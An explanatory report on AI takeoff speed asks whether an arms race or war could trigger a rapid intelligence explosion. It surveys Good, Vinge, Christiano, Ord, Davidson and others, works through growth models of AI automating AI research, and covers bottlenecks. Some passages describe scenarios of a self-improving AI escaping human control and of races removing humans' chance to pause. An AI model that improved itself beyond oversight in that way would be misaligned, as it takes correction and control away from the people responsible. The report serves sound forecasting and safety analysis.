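# Hard takeoff and gradual takeoff: whether an arms race or a war could trigger a rapid intelligence explosion

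## What hard takeoff and gradual takeoff mean

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) advances from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to superintelligence. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in almost every field. A hard takeoff lasts hours to months, which is too short for governments and other institutions to respond. A gradual takeoff lasts years or decades. Writers also call a hard takeoff "fast" and a gradual one "slow" or "soft."

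In 2005 the American mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed a military arms race among the ways a hard takeoff could happen. In an arms race, rival states each speed up a military capability because they fear the other will get it first. Vinge gave the idea one line, but it rests on two longer arguments, one about machines that design better machines and one about why competitors do not hold back. Neither argument establishes that an arms race could cause a hard takeoff.

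### Good's intelligence explosion

Computing pioneers made the first of these arguments in the 1950s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of such ideas, quotes Alan Turing as saying in 1951 that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, explained how this could happen in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow.

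Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, sketched a route to "explosive" progress, by which he meant progress "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", with giant strides every month in medicine and other pressing fields. Engineers would first build a machine with no more potential than a small lizard's brain. For far more money they could then match the potential of a human baby, and for a little more, that of a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, explain to it how it works and ask it to design a bigger and much cheaper one.

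The best-known version is in Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

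Good did not work out how long a machine would need to design its successor, or whether each successor would be harder to design than the last, and the speed of the whole process depends on both. The forum LessWrong distinguishes two ideas in its reference entry on the term. An intelligence explosion happens when a machine gets fast, consistent returns from work on its own abilities over an extended period. Hard takeoff is the stronger claim that this feedback, once it matters, produces a dramatic leap very quickly. Someone can therefore accept Good's reasoning and still expect a gradual takeoff.

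Good considered the Cold War but drew nearly the opposite lesson from the one Vinge later drew. He wrote in 1962 that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines need not fight. They would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to join into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. He ultimately wanted only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. He did not discuss how the rivalry would affect the pace of the work.

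### Vinge on competition and speed

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, took up Good's argument and called the transition to greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity. Vinge expected it within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He was vague about its speed. He thought the triggering event would probably surprise even the researchers involved, and he could only compare what might happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that" to the rise of humans among the animals.

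He was much more confident that nobody could prevent it. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because each advance in automation brings too great a competitive advantage to give up, "economic, military, even artistic". A law or custom against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He also argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous design.

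This is the closest Vinge came to a theory of how rivalry shapes the transition, but it explains only why competitors would not stop. Competitors who cannot give up automation without falling behind might still need thirty years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Vinge also did not examine any real agreement between states to forgo a weapon or a technology, and the laws against thinking machines that he mentioned came from fiction.

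Vinge used the terms soft and hard takeoff in two talks twelve years later. In the first, *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) described a hard takeoff as lasting a few days or even a few hours, and a soft one as lasting years, with time to plan and to build good relations with the new minds. In the second, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) defined a soft takeoff as one in which "the complete transition takes years", so that people might even disagree about when it began and ended. In a hard takeoff, the transition takes a very short time, "perhaps less than 100 hours, and without obvious precursors". He compared the onset to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it quite possibly beyond any rational planning.

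He then offered three stories of how a hard takeoff might come about:

- as a side effect of some random, innocent experiment;
- as a marketing coup, perhaps an inadvertent one;
- as "the chaotic climax of a military arms race".

Vinge said nothing more about the arms-race scenario in the talk. He did not explain what the rival states would be doing, why their rivalry would compress years into hours, or why the result would be more likely at the climax of a race than in its early stages. A few lines later, he called banning research an exercise in futility and added that nobody could ban secret military work on intelligence amplification, his term for raising human intelligence by linking people closely to computers. He had made the same point about prohibition in 1993.

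When Vinge gave reasons for expecting a hard takeoff, he did not mention an arms race. In a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* essay, quoted in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he described a research group deliberately working through the possible settings of its theory until one experiment succeeds and the result transforms the world in hours. He based this on the speed of malicious software such as the Slammer worm and on the rise of humans, who changed their surroundings far faster than other animals could. In an interview from the same year, published in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024), he recalled that Slammer had reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world in about 20 minutes. He also admitted that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought a transition of a hundred hours very unlikely.

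Both analogies are weak. Slammer copied one fixed program onto machines that shared a flaw, and it did not improve as it spread. Early humans were quick by the standard of natural selection, but they still took many thousands of years. Vinge himself moved some way from the second comparison. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) wrote that the Cambrian explosion, when many complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer match for what was happening, and he imagined a comparable variety arising over decades.

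Vinge returned to the arms race in an interview with Richard Marshall for the magazine *3:AM*, given after his 2011 novel *The Children of the Sky*. Asked which kind of takeoff was more likely, he answered that superhuman intelligence growing out of humanity and the internet together looked like a plausible soft takeoff. The other routes, including pure AI, could go either way, "perhaps depending on whether the context is a military arms race". This goes further than his 2005 talk, in which the race was one of three scenarios, because it suggests a race could help determine which kind of takeoff occurs. He did not explain how. In the same interview he said that a large nuclear war could be a "show stopper" for this kind of technical progress, so he did not think a race and a war would have the same effect.

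### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's economic test

Later writers changed both the boundaries and the way takeoff is measured. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the clock time between roughly human-level AI and an intelligence vastly greater than all of humanity's combined. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* reports that on his scale, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of his chapter on the subject, notes that the speed matters because it affects which responses are feasible at all.

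Bostrom's middle category is somewhat too broad, because it covers both a three-month transition, which few legislatures could react to, and a five-year one, which leaves time for laws and treaties. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew the line between the two, with days, weeks or months on the fast side and years or decades on the slow side. Under their division, which is used here, "hard" is much wider than Vinge's hundred hours, so the claim that an arms race could cause a hard takeoff is easier to defend.

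Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by the growth of world output. A takeoff is slow if output completes a doubling within some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. It is fast if the one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. At 3% a year, which is closer to the world economy's normal growth rate, doubling takes about 23 years. Even a "slow" takeoff by this definition would therefore be extremely disruptive. Christiano expected a slow takeoff but, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, still gave a fast one about one chance in three.

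The test is useful because people can check it against history. AI Impacts did so with estimates of gross world product and found only two periods in which output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. One ran from 4000 to 3000 BC. The other, for which records are sparse, ran from 10,000 to 4000 BC and included the beginnings of agriculture. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be unusual because it would break a pattern that has held for about five thousand years, but the pattern does not rule it out.

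Christiano's test can label a takeoff fast even if AI improves steadily, because AI may start as a small part of the economy, as *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. Suppose that AI accounts for a thousandth of world output, that AI's output quadruples every year, and that the rest of the economy doesn't grow. After about four and a half years, the economy begins its first one-year doubling. It has grown by only about half in the previous four years, so the test labels the takeoff fast, although the technology developed over years without a sudden jump. A slide deck, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguishes capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. The gap between the two would probably be wider in an arms race, since a state that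 keeps its best systems inside a secret military programme adds little to measured output with them until it uses them.

### Start, length, jumps and lead

Matthew Barnett compiled *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* because he asked people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff what they meant and got quite different answers. Much of the confusion is over when the takeoff starts, how long it lasts, whether progress jumps along the way, and whether one actor ends up far ahead of the rest.

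When a takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate questions, though "AI is moving fast" can refer to either. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presented them as a two-by-two table in its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in which AGI may come soon or late and the takeoff that follows may be slow or fast. Many people at the company thought the safest of the four combinations was an early start followed by a slow takeoff. Part of their reasoning was that an early start would reduce the compute overhang, the stock of existing hardware that a new AGI could use at once. With a smaller stock, further progress has to wait for new chips and data centres. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that a moratorium on large training runs would increase the overhang, so a measure meant to delay the takeoff could also shorten it. The size of this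 effect is uncertain, but its direction shows that an earlier takeoff is not necessarily a faster one.

The length of a takeoff is also separate from its smoothness. Katja Grace of AI Impacts measured the size of a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. A takeoff without jumps roughly follows the trend expected from past progress, but it can still be short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, which discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within one more year. Four years is gradual by the calendar but fast for most parliaments.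 A takeoff could also begin with a single breakthrough worth ten years of progress and then last for decades.

In their long-running debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed mainly about whether one actor would pull ahead. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to improve itself until the rest of the world could no longer control it. Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the economy double within months, but doubted any one project would outstrip everyone else. So a takeoff can be very fast and have no clear winner. Speed does magnify any existing lead, however. If capability doubles every year, a rival one month behind has about 94% of the leader's capability, but if it doubles every week, a rival four weeks behind has about 6%. Whether a lead of that size is a decisive advantage, one large enough for a state to disarm or dominate its rivals, depends on what the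 capability can do outside the laboratory.

The four don't have to go together. For example, competition between two countries could bring AGI in 2028 instead of 2035, with superintelligence following in 2043 after steady progress and the two countries staying within a few months of each other throughout. The race would then have caused an early takeoff, but a gradual one that gave neither country dominance.

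### What a race or a war could trigger

The claim that an arms race or a war would trigger a rapid intelligence explosion can therefore mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim that an arms race or a war could trigger a rapid intelligence explosion may mean that the takeoff would start earlier. Governments that fear a rival might spend more on research and hardware, and AGI would arrive sooner. Figures on budgets and chip purchases are relevant to this version of the claim, but they do not show how long it would take to get from AGI to superintelligence.

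It may mean that the takeoff runs faster once it has begun, so that a transition which would have taken ten years takes one year, or one month. Vinge's line about the climax of an arms race seems to require this meaning. The takeoff has to be compared with one that uses the same technology in a world without the race. If AI could improve itself from human level to superintelligence in a week regardless of who owned it, a race would determine when the hard takeoff happened but would not be the cause of its speed.

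Or it may mean that people lose the chance to stop. At present, the companies largely make that decision. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that people there still decide "whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems", and that more than half of the successful tasks on which its AI agents spent four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). A takeoff of a few days could leave no time to decide. A race could remove the chance to stop even in a takeoff of several years, if each side had the time and authority to pause but refused because the other might not. Vinge's 1993 argument supports this last possibility, and it does not depend on the transition taking only a hundred hours.

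## How AI that improves AI could make the transition fast

Economists and AI researchers have since built models of how long each round of design takes and how much harder the next round is, the two quantities that Good left open. The models are simple enough to work through by hand. None of them includes an arms race, so in these models a race or a war could speed up a takeoff only by changing the inputs.

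### One turn of the loop

A feedback loop begins when AI systems do research on AI. The research produces AI that does the same work with less compute or does better work, and the developer then uses the new systems for further research. The same chips now run a larger or more capable AI workforce. The next round of research goes faster, unless the remaining problems have become harder by more than the workforce has improved.

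*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large this workforce could be at the outset. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes AI that matches top experts and costs no more to run than today's systems. If expert-level AI needed a hundred times as much computation for a day's work, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000.

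The AI workforce would also grow without new chips. The price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, and software accounts for a substantial part of the fall. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, efficiency gains even at the present pace would multiply the workforce a hundredfold over months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

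How long each round of self-improvement takes depends on what the AI is improving. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. An AI system can rewrite its own scaffold, the program that feeds a model its tasks and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data, takes months, because someone has to train a new model to benefit from the improvement, and a single training run at the largest scale can take three months or more.

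The chip-design loop is slower. AI can design a better chip for existing factories, but the factories still have to make it and data centres have to install it, so each cycle typically takes years. The industrial loop, in which AI improves the factories and the machines inside them, is the slowest. Ord gives the example of developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on advanced chips, which he estimates would take decades.

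At roughly these speeds, only the software feedback loop could complete more than one or two cycles during a hard takeoff. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) therefore asked what would happen if the stock of hardware stopped growing on the day AI could do all AI research. They concluded that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating without more hardware. Most later work starts from the same thought experiment.

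### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how new ideas drive economic growth. Let A be software quality, meaning how much AI capability or AI labour a fixed amount of compute yields, and let E be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software quality rises. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional labour contributes. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, progress speeds up by less because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The larger β is, the faster the labour needed for each further 1% improvement grows as A rises.

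While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation the AI systems are the researchers, so E depends on A. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues therefore set E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

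(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Whether growth speeds up or slows down now depends on the last exponent. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If the two are equal, growth continues at a steady rate. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the last. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, and progress accelerates when r is above 1. It can also be read as the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

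The step from E to kA is exact if A measures how efficiently a given system runs. But if A measures how efficiently a developer can train a system of given ability, the step requires the effective number of researchers to rise in proportion to A, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call "potentially questionable". A thousand mediocre researchers may not be able to do what one brilliant researcher can, in which case gains in ability count for more than the equation allows. On the other hand, an equation in which copies multiply describes what Ord calls a labour explosion, and unlimited copies of a weak model would not amount to superintelligence.

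For their worked example, Chan and colleagues average estimates from three areas of AI research, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to halve the compute needed for training. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double about 8.5 times. Nine doublings take

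4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then AI would make what is now a year's progress in about five weeks. The table shows the example and extends the same calculation beyond the ninth doubling, where Chan and colleagues stop.

| Doubling of A | Time it takes | Total time elapsed | Pace afterwards, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.3 times |
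| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 months | 2.3 times |
| 6th | 1.1 months | 15.1 months | 5 times |
| 9th | 15 days | 17.2 months | 11 times |
| 12th | 7 days | 18.1 months | 26 times |
| 18th | 31 hours | 18.6 months | 130 times |

The total time would never pass 19 months, however many rows the table had. The curve has a mathematical singularity at that point, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date. Nobody in the field takes this literally, since software will run into physical limits first. The lower rows are better read as a sign that some factor outside the equation has to start determining the rate of growth before then.

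The 17-month figure also depends on the individual values of λ and β, not just their ratio, r. In the example r is about 1.39, but λ = 0.70 and β = 0.505 give the same r, and the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months. The example's λ of 1.40 is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, whereas economists normally assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is the source of the estimates, call such values unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate the two exponents separately, and they hope only that the ratio is still usable. The evidence is therefore more useful for judging whether progress would accelerate than how sharply.

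### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers in each field, and results by using estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given performance had fallen. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true value with 90% probability, are much wider. The interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would slow down.

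Counting papers misses work that crosses from one field to another. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, which came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers leaves out the effort behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025. They estimated annual logarithmic growth of 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency, and gave compute two thirds of the weight among the inputs. If doubling both compute and staff doubles research effort, those figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold of 1. This method also leaves out work done elsewhere, including the academic research OpenAI draws on. And if AI labour multiplied while compute for experiments stayed fixed, Ho and Whitfill's simplest correction would cut r to a third of its value, which would put all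 their estimates below 1.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, show how much the result depends on such corrections. They double an Epoch estimate of 1.4 for computer vision to 2.8, because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after pretraining. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware opens up, and to 1.2 because ideas would get harder to find by 2030. Each of these corrections is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60%.

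The central estimates mostly favour acceleration, but they come from a period when compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from larger machines. Research effort also grew at ordinary rates during those years. Economists have tested the Jones equation on economies growing by a few percent a year, which is far from the conditions created by a workforce that multiplies a hundredfold.

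Progress could start fast even if r is below 1. Automation would sharply increase research labour before any feedback, and Davidson and Houlden model this initial jump separately. They imagine AI that replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. Labour rises 900-fold, but they expect software progress to become only about 8 times faster, with a range of 2 to 32, because parallel workers duplicate effort and experiments still need compute. Nearly all the speed in their central case comes from this jump, since at their median values each later doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' example.

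Chan and colleagues' example starts from today's rate of progress, so it omits the jump. An eightfold jump at the start would shrink their 17 months to about two. The size of the jump therefore matters at least as much for the length of a takeoff as the exact value of r, and researchers have studied it much less.

### Solomonoff's infinity point and Ord's generation time

Models of this kind predate current AI systems. Ray Solomonoff, a machine learning theorist, worked one out for hardware in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He observed that the work of several thousand computer scientists had been halving the cost of computing about every four years. If artificial computer scientists came to equal the human ones in number and ability, he argued, the work would go twice as fast and the cost would halve in two years. Cheaper machines would then make it possible to add artificial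 scientists even faster.

Solomonoff wrote this as two linked equations. In one, the community's yearly growth equals the money spent on machines that year times the computing power a dollar buys. In the other, that computing power improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Under these equations, the community's size reaches infinity at a finite date, which depends on spending. If a year's spending would buy machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price, the wait is about 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it is about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21.5. In this model, a government that spent a hundred times as much would therefore shorten the transition less than fivefold.

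Solomonoff did not believe the infinity in his equations. He wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations stop being valid. His also depended on engineers continuing to find radically new technologies, as they had in moving from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits. He instead estimated growth by a factor of at least 100 over 11 years.

A simplified version, which Ord uses, makes it easier to see where the infinity comes from. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they now think twice as fast and make the next doubling in one year, and the one after that in half a year. The total time is

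2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The turns of the loop shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. By the ninth turn, however, the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in under three days.

Ord proves that A can become infinite by a finite date only if the time each improvement takes shrinks toward zero. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain went straight back into research. Real gains arrive in steps, because a developer has to finish a model before using it. If every step takes the same time, say three months, only a finite number of steps can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. This holds for any growth rule, even if the steps get shorter, as long as they never fall below some minimum length.

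Growth can still be extremely fast when the generation time is fixed. If every step adds the square of A, then starting from 1, five steps give 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This eventually outpaces any exponential curve, but it never reaches infinity in a finite time. The continuous form of the same rule would reach infinity after exactly three months, when the stepwise version has taken one step and only reached 2.

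According to Ord's theorem, a mathematical singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Generation times that halve each time shrink fast enough, but times of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on do not, because their sum grows without limit. The gains don't need to grow. Adding the same amount in every generation is enough if the generation times shrink quickly. Doubling time, which most forecasts use, can't replace generation time in this test. If each generation takes three months but multiplies A by ever larger factors, the doubling time falls towards zero without a singularity ever occurring.

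Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while in this report it always means λ/β. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β. In Chan and colleagues' example the two are nearly equal, at about 1.39, but only because β is close to 1.

That example changes greatly if improvements arrive in steps rather than continuously. If they took effect only once every three months, software would be about 18 times better after 18 months, while the continuous equation makes it more than a thousand times better. A millionfold improvement would take a little over three years instead of about 19 months. With the same exponents and starting pace, the continuous version is close to a hard takeoff and the stepped version is gradual.

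Three months need not be the minimum. Developers can improve a model after training instead of starting again, and they can use efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Davidson and Houlden tested the second possibility by assuming that training time halves whenever the pace of software progress doubles, which changed their results by at most two percentage points. But this assumption lets training time keep falling for as long as progress accelerates, which Ord doubts is possible. He expects the generation time to fall towards machine speed and then stop at some minimum. Growth would be faster than exponential during the fall, then exponential at a steady but very high rate until software approached its limits and progress levelled off.

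None of this makes the process safe. Ord points out that AI that made research ten times faster would bring a decade of progress every year, even if the shape of the curve didn't change.

### What a hundred-hour takeoff would need

Comparing the hundred hours in Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* with the models requires an estimate of how far human-level AI is from superintelligence. Davidson and Houlden suggest that AI as capable as the average researcher at an AI company would need about six years of progress, at recent rates, to become a superintelligent researcher. That corresponds to a millionfold rise in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with software efficiency. They call the estimate very rough.

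A millionfold rise is about 20 doublings. To fit that rise into Vinge's 100-hour transition, each round of AI improving AI could last only five hours if it brought one doubling. With tenfold gains, there would be six rounds of less than 17 hours each, and with thousandfold gains, two rounds of 50 hours each. A three-month training run lasts about 2,200 hours, 22 times as long as the entire transition.

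Some software loops are fast enough for a hundred-hour takeoff, since a system can revise its scaffold many times in an hour. But Ord argues that these loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research, and that they would soon yield little if the underlying model stayed the same. A takeoff that short would also require the slower, more important improvements to become almost as fast.

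The models do allow a hundred-hour burst at the end of a longer process. In the table, about 98 hours remain before the singularity after the 18th doubling. By then, progress has been accelerating for more than 18 months, and software is some 260,000 times better than at the start. For the developer, at least, this doesn't fit Vinge's other condition, that the transition come "without obvious precursors". Outsiders might see much less. Chan and colleagues warn that companies use their most relevant systems internally first, and that a great deal of automation could happen without anyone outside noticing.

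A single discovery could also achieve at once what the loop of AI improving AI does step by step, as in Vinge's story of a research group that tries one setting after another until an experiment works. The growth models are based on the assumption that progress follows smooth trends, so they can't rule out such a discovery, but they give no reason to expect one either. Governments could cause a different kind of jump by suddenly giving AI researchers much more compute.

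Forecasts that model AI improving AI mostly predict a transition lasting months or years. Davidson and Houlden ran their model many times with different values and found about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of overall progress within one year. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely stay on topic, and the first ChatGPT. They put the chance of more than ten years' progress in one year at about 20%, and of ten years' progress in four months at about 10%. They think thirty years' progress in one year would require a new paradigm. They describe their work as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, is faster, with about 8 months from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligent AI researcher and 5 more to superintelligence in every cognitive field. Davidson and Houlden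 put the chance of a takeoff faster than that at roughly 20%.

Present estimates therefore make a hard takeoff lasting several months a serious possibility, but give almost no support to one lasting a hundred hours. Even the figures in months assume a developer in a hurry, because Davidson and Houlden's simulations leave out any pause to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or assess the legal risk. A mandatory two-week review of each new generation would keep the generation time above two weeks, however fast the AI worked. The review would be a human choice rather than a technical requirement, and a developer who feared that a rival had no such rule would have a strong reason to drop it.

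## What could keep the transition gradual

Some limits on the speed of a takeoff are harder to remove than a safety review, which a developer can drop at any time. Research needs experiments and judgment as well as ideas, and a new system has little effect on the world until someone uses it. Researchers have argued since 2008 about how much these limits matter. In November 2026, an outside evaluator published measurements from inside a leading AI company.

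### One project or many

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued for several weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Much of the later dispute over takeoff speed goes back to that exchange.

Yudkowsky argued from evolution that the human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and follows much the same plan, yet only humans built an industrial civilisation. Natural selection produced this difference without any ability to study its own methods, whereas an AI that could rewrite its own design would use each improvement to make further ones. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction died away when each fission caused slightly less than one further fission, but doubled in intensity about every two minutes when each caused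 1.0006. Yudkowsky thought a few insights could take one project past a similar threshold while its rivals were still just short of it.

Hanson reasoned from economic history. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow many times faster, but neither let a single village or firm take over, because others copied or bought what worked. He expected that a capable AI would need more knowledge and specialised parts than any one project could build alone, and that projects that traded parts would therefore outpace one that kept everything to itself.

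Hanson was largely right about where AI's abilities would come from. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing, and several companies have models of similar strength. Yudkowsky was closer on design, since one general method produced most of these abilities. Whether ideas will keep spreading between projects is less clear. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by an outside evaluator of AI systems, and described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Hanson's argument becomes weaker if such secrecy stops ideas from spreading.

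### Weaker versions first

In the 2018 essay that proposed measuring takeoff by world output, Paul Christiano argued that people nearly always build a slightly worse version of a technology before the good one. On this view, someone will sell AI that slightly speeds up research before anyone has AI that speeds it up tenfold. Weaker systems will have already changed the world by the time the best one arrives, and its owner will have only a small lead. Christiano also answered the comparison with evolution by arguing that natural selection was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so that ability could improve quickly once it became an advantage. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, which leaves fewer large gains to find by chance.

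The transition could stay gradual even after AI improvements begin to amplify themselves. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, which compares the extra research productivity an improvement brings with the growing difficulty of the next one. Improvements amplify themselves when this number is above 1. Smooth progress can cross that threshold, and a system can do so without reaching any particular level of intelligence. The speed of growth then depends partly on how long each generation lasts. The reaction in Fermi's reactor doubled within minutes because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second. A generation of AI models can last months, and in Davidson and Houlden's median case each doubling of software quality takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

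Weaker versions have come first. When Anthropic released its coding agent in February 2025, studies had not shown conclusively that AI made engineers any faster (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). In a 2026 survey, technical workers estimated their own productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026. People tend to overestimate such gains, but Christiano's argument predicts this gradual rise.

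### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that supporters had not supplied the strong evidence needed for the claim that self-improving AI would grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He pointed out that good ideas get harder to find. Keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A process can also go no faster than its slowest necessary part allows, and energy and materials are finite. He added that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings.

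Newer data show the same pattern that Thorstad saw in chess. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by ten adds about 15 points, whatever the starting level. But if each point raises the productivity of AI research by a fixed percentage, that productivity grows exponentially as the score rises linearly. How much each point helps researchers therefore matters more than how the score grows.

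Thorstad also argues against a demanding version of the hypothesis. If growth accelerated for a year and then levelled off, the hypothesis as he states it would be false, but this could still be a hard takeoff if AI went from human level to superintelligence during that year.

### Experiments that need compute

Economists have studied compute for experiments more closely than any other possible bottleneck. An AI company with 20 million automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, using chips that the researchers also need to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how far additional research labour can make up for missing compute. If σ is above 1, research can keep speeding up through added labour alone, because researchers can design cleverer or smaller experiments.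 If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of compute caps research effort, however many researchers there are.

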